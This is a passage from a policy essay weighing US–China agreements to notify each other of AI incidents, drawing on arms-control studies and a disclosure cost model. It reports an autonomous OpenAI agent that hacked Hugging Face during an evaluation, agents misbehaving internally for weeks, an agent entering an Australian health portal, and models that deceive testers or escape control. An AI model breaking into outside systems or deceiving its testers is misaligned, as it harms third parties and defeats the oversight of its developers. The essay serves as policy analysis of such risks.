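- *C* is the cost of disclosure in lost secrets, embarrassment, and retaliation for the accident itself, such as sanctions.

Suppose H is $100 billion, s is 10% and n is 2%. If the other side is certain to trace the incident, a notice saves $8 billion, and the government should send it unless disclosure costs more than that. The saving falls to $3 billion if the chance of tracing is 50%, and to zero if it is 20%. Below 20%, a purely self-interested government would keep quiet even if disclosure were free, because the notice would create a suspicion that might never have arisen. The formula leaves out the benefit of stopping the agent sooner, which could justify a notice if the agent also threatened the sender's own networks.

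Negotiators can change each of these terms, though usually at a price:

| Term | Design that favours notice | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of tracing (d) | Developers keep records of what their agents do, and victims share traffic samples | The records may contain secrets |
| Misreading after silence (s) | A written list of triggers, so that silence stands out | A lost notice looks like concealment |
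| Misreading after notice (n) | Details that the receiver can check | They take longer to collect |
| Harm of misreading (H) | A promise to consult before retaliating | A real attacker gains time |
| Secrets | A bare first warning, with deliberately vague fields | The receiver has less to check |
| Embarrassment | Confidential notices that leave out fault | Less public pressure to fix the cause |
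| Retaliation for the accident | A promise not to punish a country for reporting | Careless developers may escape a penalty |

The travel bans that followed South Africa's report of Omicron illustrate the problem in the last row. Governments will find it hard to promise restraint in advance, since their own voters may demand a ban.

A company deciding whether to report an incident makes a similar calculation. Reporting could expose it to lawsuits and damage its reputation, while it would bear only a small part of the harm from a crisis between two states. Staying silent may therefore be rational for the company even when it is very bad for the country. This is an argument for legally requiring companies to report incidents, or for protecting those that do, rather than relying on their sense of the national interest.

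### Detection from outside

The chance of tracing an incident to its source is therefore very important. Radioactive clouds carry evidence of their origin across borders, as they did in 1986 and 2017. Some AI incidents also leave evidence abroad, but often not enough to find the source.

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion. Its staff used other AI models to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days. They worked out what the agent had touched, but not which model powered it.

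Five days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI said that its own models had carried out the attack during an evaluation. CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that agents had been misbehaving inside OpenAI for weeks, and that the company learned it was the source only when it contacted Hugging Face.

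The victim did not know where the attack had come from, and the developer knew that something was wrong but not where it had led. They worked out what had happened by talking to each other. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, the conversation would have had to pass through two governments. The case suggests that an AI agreement should provide for inquiries from victims as well as notices, as the 2013 cyber arrangement between Washington and Moscow did.

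Having even this much evidence is lucky. Australia did not notice the agent in its health statistics portal. Other events may leave no trace outside the developer, such as a model that deceives its testers or a theft of weights that the thieves haven't yet used. The chance of tracing these events is close to zero, so the formula predicts no notification unless something at home forces disclosure. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier AI developers from 2028, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Audits could make American notices more credible abroad. China's state broadcaster asked in a post why Washington didn't first subject its own companies to third-party audits, and many observers read the post as setting terms for the September talks.

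Direct inspection by a rival is much less likely. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compared 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use and how widely armies and businesses use them. Arms control agreements almost never emerged for technologies that were widely used and whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, including drones and cyber weapons. Inspectors would need to see so much to catch a violation that they would also learn too much about other things. AI seems to belong in this group.

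Notification requires less verification than a limit on AI, because nobody has to count models or confirm that the limit holds. But to prove that an agent acted without orders, a government would have to disclose its instructions and logs, and probably open its intelligence agencies to inspection. Claims about intent will therefore usually remain unverified for the incidents that matter.

A government that catches its rival hiding an incident may not say so. Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that revealing evidence of cheating can damage a state's ability to detect it next time. If an American spy inside a Chinese laboratory reported an escaped model, the US government might protect the spy rather than demand an explanation. Some breaches of a notification agreement would then go unpunished even though the other side knew of them.

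### Deception, exposed weaknesses and false alarms

Attackers can use a notification channel to send false notices, but concern for their reputation gives states some reason to be honest. In Sartori's (2002) model in *The Might of the Pen*, states deal with each other repeatedly. A reputation for honesty makes honest communication possible, and a state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate and reach its goals in the near future. Trager (2024), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, cites this as one of several ways in which costless messages between adversaries, even private ones, can affect beliefs, but accepts that costless threats sometimes change nothing when relations are highly adversarial.

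Concern for reputation deters small lies better than large ones. A government that expects to send notices for decades has little reason to risk its credibility by lying about one stolen database. A government planning to disable its rival's power grid on the eve of a war might readily give up that credibility. The receiver should therefore treat a notice as a reason to delay retaliation for a few hours while waiting for evidence, but not to lower its defences.

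The worry about exposed weaknesses has more historical precedent. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring open enough to prove compliance can also help the other side attack. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed gaps in its forces. Iraq had no banned weapons left to hide but still obstructed inspectors, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections then failed to reassure anyone, which contributed to the 2003 war.

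A notice discloses far less than an inspector could see, but Coe and Vaynman warn that voluntary reports may "enable unintended inferences about undisclosed information". For example, a rival could learn from a few years of AI notices which American laboratory is slowest to notice a theft. A notice reveals the least when the incident has already reached the rival's networks, because the rival can see part of it anyway. A first agreement that covered only cross-border incidents would therefore provide the most reassurance for the least loss of secrecy, although it would exclude the thefts and near misses that are hardest for outsiders to detect.

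When dangerous events are rare, even a fairly accurate notification rule can produce more false warnings than real ones. Suppose AI agents cause 1,000 unusual events in a year and ten are dangerous. A rule that flags 90% of the dangerous events and 5% of the harmless ones would produce nine real warnings and about 50 false ones. If it flagged only 1% of the harmless events, it would produce about ten false warnings. Officials who receive 50 false warnings a year may stop reading warnings carefully, or may blame an escaped agent for an unrelated blackout. Marking most notices as routine would help, but someone could mark a dangerous event as routine by mistake.

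### Whether agreements only reflect good relations

Governments that get along are more likely to sign agreements and less likely to fight. Peace that follows an agreement might therefore have happened anyway.

*Scraps of Paper?* (Fortna 2003) tested this objection on ceasefires, using hazard analysis to estimate the risk that fighting resumes as time passes. Stronger agreements made peace last longer, even after Fortna controlled for other influences on that risk, such as how decisive the victory was, what the war had cost and how strong each side was. Fortna's later book, *Peace Time*, adds that states usually put more effort into an agreement when peace is hardest to keep. If so, a simple comparison would understate the effect of strong agreements, much as hospitals look dangerous because sick people go there.

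Fortna's cases are good evidence that agreements between enemies can matter, but only indirect evidence about notification. The measures that worked included demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees and joint commissions for settling disputes. Only the joint commissions resemble anything in the plans for AI, which include a regular meeting to review past incidents. In every case, both sides had also just suffered through a war.

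Studies of arms control support the same conclusion. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds that states have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. The American and Soviet navies continued their reviews after détente collapsed. But Chinese officials did not take some calls after political quarrels. This evidence suggests that good relations make a channel work better, and that some channels have survived bad relations when both sides still benefited from them.

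Signing an agreement may itself influence the parties. *International Institutions* (Martin, 2010) identifies two main ways institutions might affect states, which are by creating commitments and by serving as costly signals. A voluntary AI channel does little of either, because joining requires almost nothing of a government and keeping quiet breaks no rule. The first notice that embarrasses its sender would be much stronger evidence of good faith than the signature. The Center for American Progress proposed a similar step before the September talks, suggesting that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face attack and take questions.

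### Notices and stronger limits

A further objection is that governments will settle for notification and never attempt anything harder. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) recounts a precedent from the 1990s, when many people who had campaigned for binding limits on nuclear weapons decided that voluntary transparency and cooperative projects would reduce shared dangers faster. A notification channel would also suit governments that want to talk and do nothing. Kimmel warns that Washington and Beijing may both have reasons to do this, including a wish to look responsible or to stall binding rules.

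The objection depends on stronger limits being available. Fisher (1998) saw confidence-building measures as modest first steps for states so hostile that limits on their forces may be too ambitious. The United States and China seem to be in that position on AI in 2026. On 8 September Bessent rejected a halt to development, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A notification agreement would not change that reasoning, because it doesn't assure either government that the other has slowed down.

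A notice also cannot prevent the incident it describes. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their internal models had hacked outside sites, both companies paused training on new models and largely resumed once they had changed the systems themselves to strengthen their safeguards. Notices could prevent some later incidents, but only if they contained enough detail, because a foreign developer that learned of the weakness in time might fix the same fault before its own agents exploited it.

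The Center for American Progress included both aims in its five proposals for September. The first was an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings, and the second was to define the kind of security threat that would require both countries to slow frontier development. Notices could help with that definition, because a few years of them would show how often developers lose control of their models and how much warning they get.
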